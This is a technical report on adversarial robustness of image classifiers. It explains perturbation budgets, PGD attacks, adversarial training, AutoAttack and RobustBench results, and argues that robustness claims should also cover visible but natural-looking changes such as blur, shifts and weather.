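# Visible but natural-looking adversarial changes to images, and what they show about robustness claims

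## Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true label has not changed. Most research concerns image classifiers, which take an image as a grid of numbers and return one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck", usually with a score for every class. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's answers match the labels on a large set of example images.

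Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains small images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, contains about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In both, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Software usually divides these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, so researchers write the size of a change as a fraction. For example, 8/255 means eight steps on the original scale.

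*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) gives two conditions for calling an image x′ an adversarial example of an image x. The classifier must return a different label for x′ than for x, and x′ must be "visually similar" to x. Making the second condition precise would require a formal account of human perception, so researchers mostly used a substitute, which counts x′ as similar to x if the numerical distance between them is below some small limit.

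### Norms, budgets and the attacker's knowledge

An Lp norm measures the size of a change to an image as a single number. The change has one entry for each colour value in the image. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If an attacker alters two values, by 3/255 and 4/255, the change has an L∞ norm of 4/255 and an L2 norm of 5/255.

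The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation a test allows. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, as long as no value changes by more than eight steps on the 0–255 scale. An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model. An attacker with white-box access has the network and its parameters, and can compute how each pixel value affects the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and read the answers. Engstrom and colleagues point out that an attack that follows the model's gradients needs full knowledge of the model, but an attack that tries many candidate changes needs only the outputs.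 Threat models also differ in the attacker's goal, which may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong class (a targeted attack).

### The worst case, and how to search for it

Let x be an image with true label y, let f be the classifier, and let S(x) be the set of all altered versions of x that the threat model allows. The classifier is robust on x if f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x). Robust accuracy, in the ideal sense, is the share of test images on which the classifier is robust. It is a worst-case measure, so an image does not count towards it if the classifier mislabels even one version in S(x). A classifier can do well against random noise of a given size and still have a robust accuracy near zero for perturbations of that size.

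Nobody can check every member of S(x). On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings (eight steps down, eight up, or no change), so the number of possible images can have nearly 3,800 digits. Testers therefore run attacks and report robust accuracy as the share of test images the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. This figure can overestimate the model's true robustness but not underestimate it, because a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed.

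The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability, and on the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel value the direction in which a small move would raise the loss. *DASH* (2026) writes out the version for an L∞ budget, which runs as follows:

1. Add random noise between −ε and ε to every value of the image.
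2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times.

In symbols, x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign ∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)), where Π is the projection back into the budget. For a pixel value of 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, the allowed range is 92 to 108. If the random start puts the value at 103 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version, with a step of size ε. Real tests use many more steps. The default in *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, is 100 steps of 2/255 within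 a budget of 8/255.

Adversarial training puts the same attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the developer first runs a few steps of PGD against the network as it currently stands. The network then classifies the attacked images, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them, with the true labels unchanged. Because the network has now changed, the next batch needs new attacks. Formally this is a minimum over a maximum:

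min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximization is the attacker's search for the worst change δ, and the outer minimization is the search for the parameters θ that perform best against that attacker.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite an estimate of 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. To reduce this, they trained first on shrunken images with one PGD step, then briefly on full-size images with three. In a trial on ImageNet, the short second stage raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 39.3% to 52.5%.

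Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Papers usually report clean accuracy, measured on the original images, and robust accuracy, measured on attacked ones, as *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) defines them. They seldom report what the same network would have scored without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that comparison for 186 published robust models. Where the clean accuracy of the exact architecture under ordinary training was known, the robust versions scored an average of 7.9 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet at 4/255.

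### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A tester who chooses PGD's settings badly, or who wants the model to look robust, can end up with a weak attack. AutoAttack removes most of that freedom by using a fixed set of four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists as two variants of Auto-PGD, plus the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and Square Attack. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically. One variant is untargeted, and the other targets particular wrong classes and uses a different loss. Fast Adaptive Boundary looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another class. Square Attack is a black-box method that alters random square patches. It needs no gradients, so it helps to expose models whose gradients are misleading. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks.

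The four attacks do not contribute equally. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that on its models the other two attacks found nothing that Auto-PGD had missed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes tests that omit Fast Adaptive Boundary on the grounds that it is too weak to matter.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests published models with AutoAttack under common rules. Its maintainers set it up because more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness had left it unclear which defences worked and which only appeared to. They also accept adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a particular defence, and show each model's lowest demonstrated accuracy next to its AutoAttack accuracy. The table gives the leading entries on the four tracks for Lp-bounded attacks.

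| Track | Budget | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% (best known attack) | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% (AutoAttack) | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% (best known attack) | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% (AutoAttack) | Bunzel |

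CIFAR-100 is a sister set of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. WideResNet and Swin are two families of neural network.

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, an ordinary network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack at this budget. Adversarially trained networks score higher under attack. The one that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 scores 44.04%, and the leader as of late 2026, a 2024 model trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, scores 73.71%. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model anywhere on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

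The 62.12% on ImageNet may well be too high, because it comes from AutoAttack alone. The network uses MeanSparse, an operator that developers add to a finished network to flatten small variations in its internal signals. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse seemed to lift the leading model to 75.28%, until a version of Auto-PGD adapted to the operator brought the figure down to 73.10%, below the score of the same network without it. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench records a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a robust Swin-L without the operator scores 59.6% on ImageNet.

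Their own largest model does considerably better than either. It has about a billion parameters and was trained on more than five billion samples. On the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses, it reached 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 83.9% clean accuracy. This is the best reported result on ImageNet, although the model is not among the 30 that Bunzel catalogued from the leaderboard.

The choice of test images can also change results by two or three points. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report 62.3% for the publicly released robust Swin-L on a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with the 59.6% above on 5,000. The standard error with 1,000 images is about 1.5 points.

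### How 8/255 and 4/255 became usual

These budgets seem to have become conventions through repeated use. Madry and colleagues, whose 2018 paper made PGD-based adversarial training the standard defence, used a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and released their model as a public challenge. Anyone who wanted to compare a new defence with theirs had to test at the same budget. RobustBench then started with the settings researchers had studied most and wrote them into its rules. The convention is now exact enough that seven entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard carry a note because they used 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255.

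For ImageNet the common budget became 4/255, which *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) already called the most popular threat model on that dataset. A likely reason for halving the budget from 8/255 is that ImageNet is harder. At 8/255, the best robust accuracy falls from 73.71% with ten classes to 42.66% with a hundred, and ImageNet has a thousand. This explanation is inferred from the scores and is not documented.

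These budgets are small enough that nobody seriously doubts that the true label still applies, so testers do not have to ask people what each attacked image shows. They are also large enough to reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero. Researchers often call such budgets imperceptible because the changes are meant to go unnoticed, but only an experiment can show whether people miss a change of 8/255.

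### What pixel distance gets wrong

The case for small Lp budgets is that two images with close enough pixel values look alike. But Engstrom and colleagues stress that the converse does not always hold, since a small rotation or shift can produce a very large pixel distance between images that still look alike.

A single row of grey pixels that crosses from black to white is enough to show it. Blur the row by replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, or leave it sharp and move it one pixel to the right:

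| Version | Pixel values across the edge | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255 | none |
| Three-pixel average | 0, 0, 85, 170, 255, 255 | 85/255 |
| One-pixel shift | 0, 0, 0, 0, 255, 255 | 255/255 |

The blur averages two black values and one white value for the last black pixel, which therefore rises by a third of the full range, to 85. The first white pixel falls by the same amount. The shift changes one pixel from white to black. In a photograph, either change would leave the object as recognisable as before, yet the largest pixel change is more than ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 for the blur and about 32 times the budget for the shift.

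Few edges in photographs go from pure black to pure white, but the conclusion does not depend on that much contrast. At an isolated edge, a three-pixel average stays within 8/255 only if the two sides differ by at most 24 steps out of 255, and a one-pixel shift only if they differ by at most eight. Almost any visible outline of an object has more contrast than that.

The L2 norm also counts the blur and the shift as large changes. In a CIFAR-sized image with a black left half and a white right half, the blur changes two columns of pixels, or 192 colour values, by one third of the full range each, for an L2 size of about 4.6. The shift changes 96 values by the full range, for a size of about 9.8. Both are far above RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Noise that changes every value in the image by 8/255 has an L2 size of only about 1.7, which is smaller than that of the faint blur.

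To allow small shifts of an image without allowing every possible change, a test has to measure movement in its own unit, such as pixels of displacement, and blur by the width or strength of the averaging. Simply raising the L∞ budget until it includes the shifts doesn't work, because a budget of 255/255 allows any image to become any other image, and no classifier could be robust to that.

### Three ranges of change

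It is better to sort image changes by what people see than by a single distance. Some changes go unnoticed, such as shifting every colour value in a photograph of a dog by a step or two. Others are visible but label-preserving. If the photograph is slightly out of focus, tilted by ten degrees or streaked with snow, people can see that something is different but still say that it shows a dog. Label-changing changes include a blur so heavy that the dog could be any animal, or an edit thorough enough to turn it into a cat.

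The classifier should keep its answer in the first two ranges and change it in the third. A test that extends into the third range will therefore penalize a model for correctly changing its answer.

The borders between the ranges depend on the type of change and on the image, so they do not lie at any fixed ε. Noise with an L∞ size of 255/255 can wipe out a picture, while a one-pixel shift of the same L∞ size is barely visible and may go unnoticed without the original for comparison. A three-pixel shift is trivial in a photograph 224 pixels wide, but in a CIFAR-10 image it is nearly a tenth of the width.

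This report is about image changes that are visible but look natural. Researchers disagree about whether a real attacker needs to go unnoticed, but blur, movement and bad weather also occur without an attacker. RobustBench includes some of these changes in a separate test on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test images with ready-made corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. Because the corruptions are the same for every model, the scores measure how well a classifier handles typical damage, but not how well it would do if someone searched for the blur or shift it handles worst.

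## Deciding which visible changes a robustness claim must cover

Before running any attack, the tester has to decide which altered images belong in S(x), because a robustness claim covers only those images. If people will try to fool the model, the choice depends on their goals and constraints. If the main problems are rain, dirt and cheap cameras, it depends on how often each of them degrades an image.

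### What attackers are free to change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by whether they must start from a given image and by what has to survive in the image they submit. They arrived at five classes:

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
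| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content clear | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped or re-filmed from a screen |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks to people like a real input | A banned visitor who passes a face-recognition camera and guards in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | An advertisement sent as an image to get past a spam filter |
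| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Small Lp budgets come closest to the first class. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only within an Lp limit. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still defines adversarial perturbations as imperceptible changes.

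Gilmer and colleagues then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to go unnoticed, and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps attackers, because they can deny the tampering or use the same trick for longer, but if a subtle change fails, they can usually try an obvious one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues base this finding on their own search, and they allow that a realistic case could still turn up.

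Some attackers don't need to alter images. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model mislabels one. Adversarial training makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The leading ImageNet model on RobustBench mislabels 21.2% of unaltered test images, so an attacker who submits five at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one error.

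Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others about how much this matters, and the paper prints his view separately. He argues that security depends less on the number of errors than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that developers should base the balance between clean and robust accuracy on how often they expect attacks. If a defence lowers clean accuracy by *a* points and raises accuracy under attack by *b* points, it reduces total errors only when attacked images make up more than a/(a + b) of all inputs. That share is about 10% for a gain of 70 points and a loss of 7.9 points, the average loss Bunzel found on CIFAR-10. The calculation assumes that every attacker stays within the budget.

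### Why a pixel distance cannot draw the line

Even when an attacker needs to be subtle, pixel distance is a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked whether a small Lp distance is necessary or sufficient for two images to look alike.

It is not necessary, since a slight rotation or shift can produce a large distance, as Engstrom and colleagues had already pointed out.

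To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 people, who chose one of ten labels for each image. One group saw the originals, a second saw images altered to fool a neural network, and a third saw images altered by about the same amount to fool people as well. The first study used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and measured changes with the L0 norm, which counts altered pixels.

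| Images and size of change | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4–5% of pixels on average (L0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages show how often people chose the true label. A small distance therefore does not guarantee that people will still choose it, at least at these sizes. But the CIFAR-10 L∞ budget of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and the L2 budget of 6 is twelve times RobustBench's 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds.

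Even attacks limited to 8/255 may change what people see in an image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks on CIFAR-100 within this budget "not infrequently" did so. In its two illustrations, a house comes to look like a road, and a sea like a mountain. The note gives no rate, so it is a reason to check some of the attacked images, but not to abandon the budget.

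The problem is much worse with larger changes. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) change a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L∞ size of 240/255. The picture still shows a rose hip after added noise, motion blur or stronger colours, but after the fourth change it shows something else. No single ε can separate the first three changes from the fourth, because all four are the same size.

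Their alternative, Projected Displacement, takes account of the direction of a change δ as well as its size:

d(x, δ) = max over u of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) ]

Each u is a direction in which the image x would eventually enter another class. The product ⟨δ, u⟩ measures how far δ moves x in that direction, and g(x, u) is the distance at which the class changes. Motion blur can change pixel values a lot and still score low, because it does not move the image far towards another class. In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the directions from training images, so the measure depends on how well those images represent the classes.

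No simple replacement for the Lp norms has emerged. A behavioural experiment in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that neither pixel norms nor several alternatives matched the point at which people notice a difference.

### The case for small budgets

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call Lp budgets "highly limited" as a model of real threats but still defend them as a research target. One reason is that they make claims precise, so anyone can try to falsify a claim of robustness at 8/255 by looking for an image within the budget that breaks it. The results are also easy to score, because the original label normally still applies.

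A threat model that allows visible changes, such as "any rotation of up to ten degrees", can be as precise as "any change of up to 8/255". But when changes are visible, the tester can't assume that the original label still applies and needs evidence of what people see in the changed image.

A common budget also lets researchers compare results. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a strong case for this in *Position*. Their subject is mainly language models, where an attacker can type anything and it is often unclear what counts as a successful attack. The image problem is better defined, because researchers can change pixels by at most 8/255 and count the errors. But this ranks models only by their resistance to small pixel changes, so someone choosing a model that must withstand blur needs a ranking on blur.

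Shared rules should also make results harder to game, since developers cannot choose a threat that suits their model. This has worked only in part. By 2018, three papers had shown that 18 defences in total were less robust than reported. AutoAttack has helped since then, but it still overestimated the robustness of MeanSparse on CIFAR-10. The European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, but *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that methods for checking attacks lag behind the attacks themselves.

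Some visible changes are easier to test reliably. A rotation and a shift take only a few numbers to describe, so a tester can try many combinations. Carlini and colleagues note that such a brute-force search does not depend on gradients, which a defence can make misleading.

The hardest argument to answer is that a model that fails within a small budget has already failed. Carlini and colleagues consider it almost certain that a model without Lp robustness will also fail under more realistic threats. Rando and colleagues describe robustness within an Lp budget as necessary but not sufficient. This follows directly if the attacker's options include all the small changes, because a failure on any of them is then also a failure on the full set, while success on them leaves the other changes untested.

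The changes an attacker can make depend on the case. Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel value, but someone who defaces a road sign can't. A model could therefore fail against pixel changes of up to 8/255 and still read every defaced sign correctly.

Gilmer and colleagues showed how badly a model can perform when changes exceed the limit it was trained to withstand. They tested a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on MNIST to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3, and that nobody had broken within that limit. Their attack could change background pixels by any amount but had to leave the digit and its immediate surroundings alone. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a line at a random angle across the image, which required no knowledge of the network. The median number of tries needed to cause an error was six.

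Researchers still disagree about where to focus. Rando and colleagues argue that a field that cannot solve a carefully limited problem has little hope of solving a vaguer one. Gilmer and colleagues object that the best methods for the Lp problem train directly on the test metric and do not seem to carry over to other threats. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls for a "paradigm shift" towards natural variation such as lighting and weather.

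Rando and colleagues recommend formal problems for research that aims to improve scientific understanding, but they accept less exact ones in work on real vulnerabilities. A robustness claim about a deployed product concerns real vulnerabilities, so it should also cover changes that exceed a small pixel budget.

Another practical argument for leaving out visible changes is that somebody may notice them. Sharif and colleagues give the example of airport staff, who can detain a person wearing a disguise. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, replies that a person cannot check every input, and that inspecting faces by hand defeats the purpose of an automated system that verifies millions of them. An operator is a safeguard if they see each input before the model's answer takes effect and can recognise tampering. But a slightly blurred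 or tilted picture looks like an ordinary bad photograph, so even an attentive operator may let it through.

### Worst-case and typical-case tests

Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure. A typical-case test shows how often the model fails when nobody is searching for its weaknesses. In symbols, with c standing for a corruption such as fog or blur:

- Typical case: the average, over corruptions c, of P[f(c(x)) = y]
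- Worst case: P[f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)]

Typical-case and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose that, for every image, a classifier is wrong at exactly one of 100 blur settings. Its typical-case accuracy is 99% if all settings are equally likely, but its worst-case accuracy is 0%.

The best-known typical-case benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups:

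- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which imitate poor light, the graininess of light itself and bit errors
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression

For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates at the five levels and divide the sum by the total for AlexNet, an older network. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, and lower is better. The later network ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%. On clean images, its error rate is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. So ResNet-50's relative advantage over AlexNet is much smaller on corrupted images than on clean ones.

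The mCE gives every corruption equal weight, but a real camera may be used in fog every week and never behind frosted glass. A tester who knows how often each problem occurs should weight the results accordingly. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C also lacks rotations, shifts and objects that block part of the view. Hendrycks and Dietterich put small rotations and shifts in a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, which measures how often a model's prediction changes from one frame to the next.

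High scores on benchmarks of this generation are also less informative than they used to be. Training sets collected from the web already contain blurred and compressed pictures, and *LAION-C* (2025) reports that recent models' scores on these benchmarks are saturating. The scores still measure how well a model handles blur, but they no longer show whether it can handle distortions that were absent from its training data. LAION-C therefore uses six distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web data.

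Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. A deliberate search can also make a mild change much more damaging. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), randomly generated snow had little effect on classifiers, while lighter snow optimised by an attack caused confident errors.

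A worst-case figure does not predict the error rate on an ordinary snowy day, so a tester concerned with both attackers and ordinary damage has to run both kinds of test. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing any defence meant to improve robustness in general with random rotations and shifts, common corruptions and increasing amounts of Gaussian noise. They add that developers should not train on these changes directly, because the results would then be weak evidence of robustness to other changes.

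### An example: an upload filter

Suppose that a social-media service wants to block intimate pictures that people post to harass someone. Gilmer and colleagues discuss this case as an example of content-preserving changes. The uploader has particular pictures and needs the victim to remain recognisable, but does not care whether viewers notice the editing. Assume that the filter's task is to recognise intimate pictures of an identifiable person, and that no moderator sees a picture before it appears. A reasonable scope for the robustness claim would then be:

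| Change | In the test? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, borders, a photograph of a screen | Yes | People already use similar tricks against copyright filters |
| Shifts, rotations, mirroring and mild warps | Yes | They are easy to make and leave the person recognisable |
| Blur, compression and shrinking | Yes, while the person is recognisable | They also happen when people copy and repost pictures |
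| Colour filters, lines, text and stickers | Yes | They can leave the important parts of the picture intact |
| Generated edits that keep the person and the nudity | Yes | The harm to the victim is the same |
| Pixel changes of up to 8/255 | Yes | The uploader controls every pixel value |
| Any edit that makes the person unrecognisable | No | The true label has changed, and the uploader's aim has failed |
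| Replacing the victim with someone else | No | The result is a picture of another person and needs its own label |
| Natural fog and frost | No | They seldom affect such pictures |
| A link to a picture on another site | No | The filter never receives the image, so the service needs another safeguard |

This attacker benefits only when the filter lets a prohibited picture through, so the worst-case test should start from prohibited pictures and count the misses. The service should measure false alarms separately, on ordinary permitted uploads. It also needs a typical-case test with random crops, photo filters and compression, because many uploaders will just try a few edits. If the filter misses 5% of such edits and the misses are independent, someone who tries 20 edits has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

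The tester also has to decide what the attacker knows. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that it may be fair to assume limited access, since the service can ban an account after the first blocked upload. But their line attack on MNIST typically needed only six tries, so the assumption is safe only if banned users cannot easily open new accounts. A white-box test, which gives the attacker full knowledge of the filter, is more cautious because a filter that withstands such an attacker will also withstand one who knows less.

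A system that reads road signs would need a different list of changes. The test would include fog, frost, glare and motion blur, but not mirroring, which turns a "keep left" arrow into a "keep right" arrow. It would also leave out signs covered by a bag, because the image no longer shows what is on the sign and the car has to rely on something else, such as a map.

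## What happens as the pixel budget grows

The uploader in the filter example can set every pixel and does not care whether viewers notice, so they need not stay within 8/255. The easiest way to extend a robustness test to visible changes is to keep the usual Lp attack and raise ε. Beyond some budget, however, the attack starts to change what the image shows, and some of the "errors" it finds are then correct answers.

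People notice pixel changes well before that point. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that observers could tell that most attacked images had been altered once ε reached 4/255, and more than 80% of them at 8/255. The threshold for noticing varies with the images. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on scanned ballots, puts it between 8/255 and 16/255.

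### Noise on ordinary models, other classes on robust ones

Large perturbations look different depending on the model under attack. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) ran PGD with budgets far larger than their training budgets and looked at the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network at 4/255 and attacked it at about 32/255. On a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes, they attacked at about 64/255, fifty times the training budget.

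Attacks on ordinary networks produced noisy copies of the original image, while attacks on adversarially trained networks produced images that people could often take for members of another class. When Tsipras and colleagues gradually blended an original into its attacked version, the transition between the two classes was smooth and fairly convincing.

They attribute this to the two kinds of network relying on different features, which they illustrate with artificial data. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and many weak features, which are random noise shifted slightly, by η, towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9%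 of the time. An ordinary classifier does best by relying on that average.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can change every lean from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the average wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.94, so someone who judges by it would see no real difference. This case corresponds to the noisy copies.

Adversarial training at this budget teaches the classifier to ignore the weak features, because under attack they do more harm than good. Without them, the classifier is right only 95% of the time, which may be one reason adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. But to fool it, an attacker has to push the strong feature past zero, which takes a change of more than 1. In a photograph, strong features might be the outline of a ship or the ears of a cat, and an attack that alters them has to draw parts of something else.

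The proof covers only the artificial data, but other results are consistent with it. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also got images that resembled the target class when they used randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The effect therefore doesn't depend on adversarial training. It is also strong enough for *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) to use a robust classifier's gradients to steer an image generator towards a chosen class.

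A large-budget attack on an ordinary network usually doesn't change an image's correct label, but a tester learns little from it because accuracy is already close to zero at 8/255. The tester could learn more from larger budgets on a robust network, but there the same attack is more likely to change the correct label.

### Plotting robust accuracy against ε

Robust accuracy at one budget is a single point on a curve of accuracy against budget. To draw the whole curve, the tester finds, for each test image x, the size d(x) of the smallest perturbation that makes the model mislabel it. If the model already mislabels the original, d(x) is zero. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε.

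Take five test images. The model mislabels one of them without any attack, and the attack breaks the others at 3/255, 6/255, 10/255 and 20/255:

| Budget ε | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

Some attacks search directly for the smallest successful perturbation, so one run per image gives the whole curve. PGD works at a fixed budget, but *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes a binary search for the smallest budget at which it succeeds. If PGD succeeds on an image at 16/255, the next run uses 8/255. If that run fails, the next uses 12/255, and the search continues by halving the interval.

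Like any robust accuracy figure, the curve can overstate a model's robustness but not understate it. So when two attacks on the same model give different curves, the lower curve comes from the stronger attack, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* explains.

Borji (2022) points out in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* that human accuracy also falls as perturbations grow, so the ideal accuracy curve is not a flat line at 100%.

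### Why an unlimited attack has to succeed

Carlini and colleagues recommend increasing the budget until accuracy reaches zero. At 255/255 the attacker can submit any image, so an attack can always succeed unless the model gives every image the same label. If accuracy levels off at 20% however large the budget, the attack has missed errors that must exist for a fifth of the images, and it has probably missed some at 8/255 too.

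Accuracy should collapse long before 255/255. On a 0-to-1 scale, every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every test image into the same grey square. The model then makes the same prediction for every image, which is correct at most 10% of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes. A claim of 30% robust accuracy at this budget must be wrong, whatever the defence.

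A common cause of such results is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the errors. The model's output may be almost flat around the image, for instance, so that PGD has no direction to follow. Carlini and colleagues suggest several ways to find out:

- Double the number of steps. If this produces more errors, the attack had not finished.
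- Compare PGD with a one-step attack, which should do worse.
- Run an attack that needs no gradients, or try a few hundred thousand random perturbations on some of the images. If these find errors that PGD missed, PGD is not working properly.
- Build the adversarial examples on a similar, undefended model and submit them to the defended one.

Robust accuracy that rises with the budget is an even clearer sign that something is wrong with the test. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a network whose robust accuracy was 0% at 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255. The network's true robust accuracy cannot rise this way, because the larger budget includes every image that the smaller one allows. When the attack used a different loss function, accuracy was zero at both budgets. A tester who sees such a rise should at least count every attack that succeeded at a smaller budget as a success at the larger ones,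 since the same altered image is still allowed.

The check can expose a broken attack, but reaching zero does not prove that an attack is strong. A poor attack may also get there eventually by wrecking the image.

### Models can swap places

If two models' curves cross, which model looks better depends on the budget. Dong and colleagues compared standard PGD-based adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that trains the network to give similar outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image. TRADES did better on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and worse at 0.15 (about 38/255).

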